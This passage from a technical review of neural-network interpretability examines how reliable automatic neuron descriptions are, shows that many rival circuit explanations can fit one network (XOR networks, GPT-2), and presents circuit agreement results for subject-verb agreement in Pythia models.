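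In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of error in GPT-4's descriptions of MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% whose descriptions had scored best in the original project. Precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50, with an average F1 of 0.56. One neuron, supposedly for reflexive pronouns, was active at "themselves" in one sentence but not at "herself" in another, and was also active in a sentence about twisting a doorknob. The test was strict because it counted any positive activation, however weak, as active.

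The original scoring missed these errors because it used only ten text excerpts per neuron, five of which contained the neuron's highest activations. If a neuron responds to "2000" but its description also includes "2001", ten excerpts will rarely contain "2001" and reveal the mistake.

Huang and colleagues also trained a probe on the activations of several neurons at once to predict whether a description applied. They used either the neurons with the most similar descriptions or random ones.

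| Neurons given to the probe | F1 with matching descriptions | F1 with random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, the descriptions had almost stopped mattering. Much of the information was evidently in neurons whose descriptions did not mention it.

Descriptions of individual neurons can miss a distributed code, as the earlier example of 100 neurons that each shift by 0.2 shows. Together, these neurons identify the subject's number 98% of the time. A given neuron's activation exceeds 2 on about 2.5% of sentences, and 72% of these have a plural subject. In a typical list of ten top sentences, about seven would have plural subjects and three singular ones, and a reader could easily overlook this imbalance. Even the correct description, "slightly more active for plural subjects", would have a correlation of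 only about 0.2 with the neuron's activation.

### Do described neurons affect the output?

To test whether the descriptions identified neurons that the model uses, Huang and colleagues swapped neurons' activations between sentences. One task was to continue "They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also" with "played". On most tasks, swapping the neurons with the most relevant descriptions had about as much effect as swapping random ones. Swapping neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words had much larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% by correlation accounted for 80% of the effect, so the model did use a subset of neurons, which selecting neurons by their descriptions had missed.

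They found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. However, Arora and colleagues later changed a model's answers by scaling one neuron, which was described as responding to "is" in references to state capitals. In most of their examples, scaling it could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron came from a search for neurons that affect the output, which may be why it had more influence than neurons chosen by their descriptions.

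Automatic descriptions have since become more detailed. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* reports a shift from describing neurons to describing SAE features, and towards evaluations that combine predicted activations, activating inputs and causal effects. Other methods still describe neurons but allow each one several meanings. *DUNE* (2026) gives the example of a neuron described as detecting "mathematical limits and infinity" that is also active on text about a chicken-and-waffles restaurant. The method divides neurons into subunits with narrower descriptions, such as sports statistics or measurements.

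Current tests may still be too easy for syntax. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses a language model to write 40 sentences that should activate a neuron and 40 that are unrelated to its description. A description like "plural nouns" could pass this test even if the neuron responded only to plural subjects. Minimal pairs would make better negative examples because the two sentences differ only in the property that the description names. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) addresses another weakness by having people judge descriptions across the whole range of activations, including weak ones.

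### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation of the same behaviour may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for alternative explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

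The researchers tested every possible circuit in this network by removing everything else, and 85 circuits still gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", consistent with its activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. They looked for neurons that could represent the result of each step, so that swapping those neurons' activations changed the network's output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. A perfect score on swaps therefore did not determine which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

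The median number of circuit interpretations grew with the size of the network, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations.

These counts exaggerate the difficulty somewhat. XOR has only four possible inputs, which constrain a circuit much less than thousands of varied sentences would, and two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection. The test also checked only whether a circuit worked alone. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring that the network fail without the circuit, among other criteria. They acknowledge that their results may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why.

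### Rival circuits in language models

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found a similar problem in GPT-2 Small on the task of predicting which of two people receives an object. Mahale combined published options for seven choices, such as how to score a circuit and what to replace the excluded activity with, and 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined connections. A fixed procedure labelled each circuit by its main layers and its size. The two most common labels were "early layers, distributed" (41%) and "late layers, sparse" (28%).

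Whether this behaviour looked sparse or distributed thus depended on the analysis. The combination of replacement method and source of replacement values accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale). The circuits also behaved differently from one another. However, a third of them contained only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, so it is possible that many were poor explanations rather than equally good alternatives. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the labels, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the main layers.

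Evidence on subject-verb agreement is more encouraging. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the search procedure fixed and varied how common the nouns were. The five Pythia models had to choose between "is" and "are" after a subject and an attractor. In the largest model, circuits found with different groups of nouns shared 54% of their connections on average, compared with 59% for circuits from repeated searches with the same group. Across the models, connections specific to one group helped with other groups 94% to 99% as much as with their own. The connections that appeared in at least three of five circuits recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

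Makou and colleagues conclude that the searches had sampled different parts of one mechanism. To check that their method could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the text or from memory. Components specific to one way of answering did not help with the other. The agreement results concern connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so they do not show that different sets of neurons would be equally interchangeable.

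### When several answers are acceptable

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on these grounds. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

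In a distributed code, many different sets of neurons should be enough to identify a feature. Any 50 of the 100 neurons in the earlier example identify the subject's number with 92% accuracy, and there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50. All of these sets sample the same direction, so they are not rival theories. It would be a mistake to pick one set and claim that grammatical number is encoded only there. By contrast, "the verb agrees with the subject" and "the verb agrees with the second word" are rival theories, even if both fit every sentence in an experiment. Accepting both would leave open whether the model follows a rule of syntax.

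### From a list to a rule

The pragmatic reply also sets a low standard for understanding. Someone could list the 200 or so MLP neurons in Arora and colleagues' agreement circuits without knowing how the model finds the subject. Describing each neuron accurately might not be enough either. In the earlier two-neuron code for "The keys to the cabinet", the first neuron is nonzero only when both nouns have the same number, and the second only when their numbers differ. Both descriptions are correct, but the rule about subjects appears only in the next layer's weights, which add the two activations.

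Lakretz and colleagues could predict the LSTM's failure on nested sentences because the account of its two number cells explains how the parts work together. A list of neurons with a high faithfulness score does not predict how the network will handle a construction that was not used to compile the list.
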